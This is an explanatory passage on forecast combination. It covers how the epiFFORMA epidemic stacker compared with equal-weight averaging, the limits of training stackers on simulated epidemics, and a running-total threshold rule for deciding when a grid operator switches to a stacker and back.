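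Murph and colleagues tested epiFFORMA's forecasts one to four weeks ahead on 11 real datasets covering diseases such as COVID-19, dengue and measles. Its mean absolute error averaged 87.9% of the equal-weight combination's, and its root mean squared error averaged 93.7%. Equal weights did slightly better for mumps on both measures and for chikungunya on root mean squared error. About 40% of epiFFORMA's weights were close to equal. It did best when cases began to surge and just after a peak, and was closer to equal weights at other times.

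The comparison wasn't entirely even, because Murph and colleagues gave epiFFORMA nine models but left one of them out of the equal-weight combination. That model assumes that an epidemic's decline will mirror its rise, which is useful mainly at a peak. They also report that experiments on both real and synthetic data supported the use of ranks, so real epidemics had some influence on the design.

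Simulation works only when the base forecasters can run on simulated data. Human experts, for example, can't forecast 60,000 simulated epidemics. A grid operator could simulate demand and weather, but the stacker would then learn any mistakes in the simulation. A forest trained this way would learn them too, and its intervals would reflect the simulated forecast errors unless the operator corrected the intervals using real errors.

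### Switching only after a lead

The operator can also run the stacker alongside the average and keep using the average until the stacker outperforms it by a large enough margin. Stacking in several layers also chooses between methods by their recent results, but doesn't require a minimum margin.

Diebold and Shin describe a related rule by Bürgi and Sinclair, which keeps a forecaster only if it has beaten the simple average in more than a set share of past periods. The rule does not account for the size of the losses, so it could favour a stacker like the boosted trees in the benchmark by Bosch and colleagues, which usually beat the median but sometimes had enormous errors.

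A running total avoids this weakness. Each day, the operator adds the average's loss minus the stacker's loss to the total, and switches if the total passes a threshold. Beck and colleagues plot a similar running total to show when their hedged forest did relatively better or worse.

To set the threshold, suppose the daily difference has a standard deviation of 0.3, in units of the average's typical daily loss. If the two methods are equally good and the days are independent, the total after 100 days has a standard deviation of 0.3 × √100 = 3. Once the total reaches a threshold, it is about equally likely to finish above or below it, so the chance of ever reaching the threshold in that period is about twice the chance of finishing above it. A threshold of 1.96 × 3 = 5.9 therefore gives about a 5% chance of switching by mistake within the 100 days. An operator watching ten stackers needs a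 threshold of about 8.4. If the daily differences have a correlation of 0.5 from one day to the next, the threshold for one stacker rises to about 10.

A stacker that is truly 10% better gains 0.1 a day, so it takes about 59 days to reach a threshold of 5.9. One that is 5% better takes about 118 days. In both cases, waiting adds about 5.9 days' worth of typical loss.

The stacker can also lose its lead after the switch. In the US COVID-19 hub, a switching rule might well have chosen the trained combination of case forecasts just before its advantage ended. The operator therefore also needs a rule for returning to the average, such as restarting the total at the switch and switching back if the stacker falls 5.9 behind. This limits the damage from a slow decline but can't prevent a very large error on a single day.
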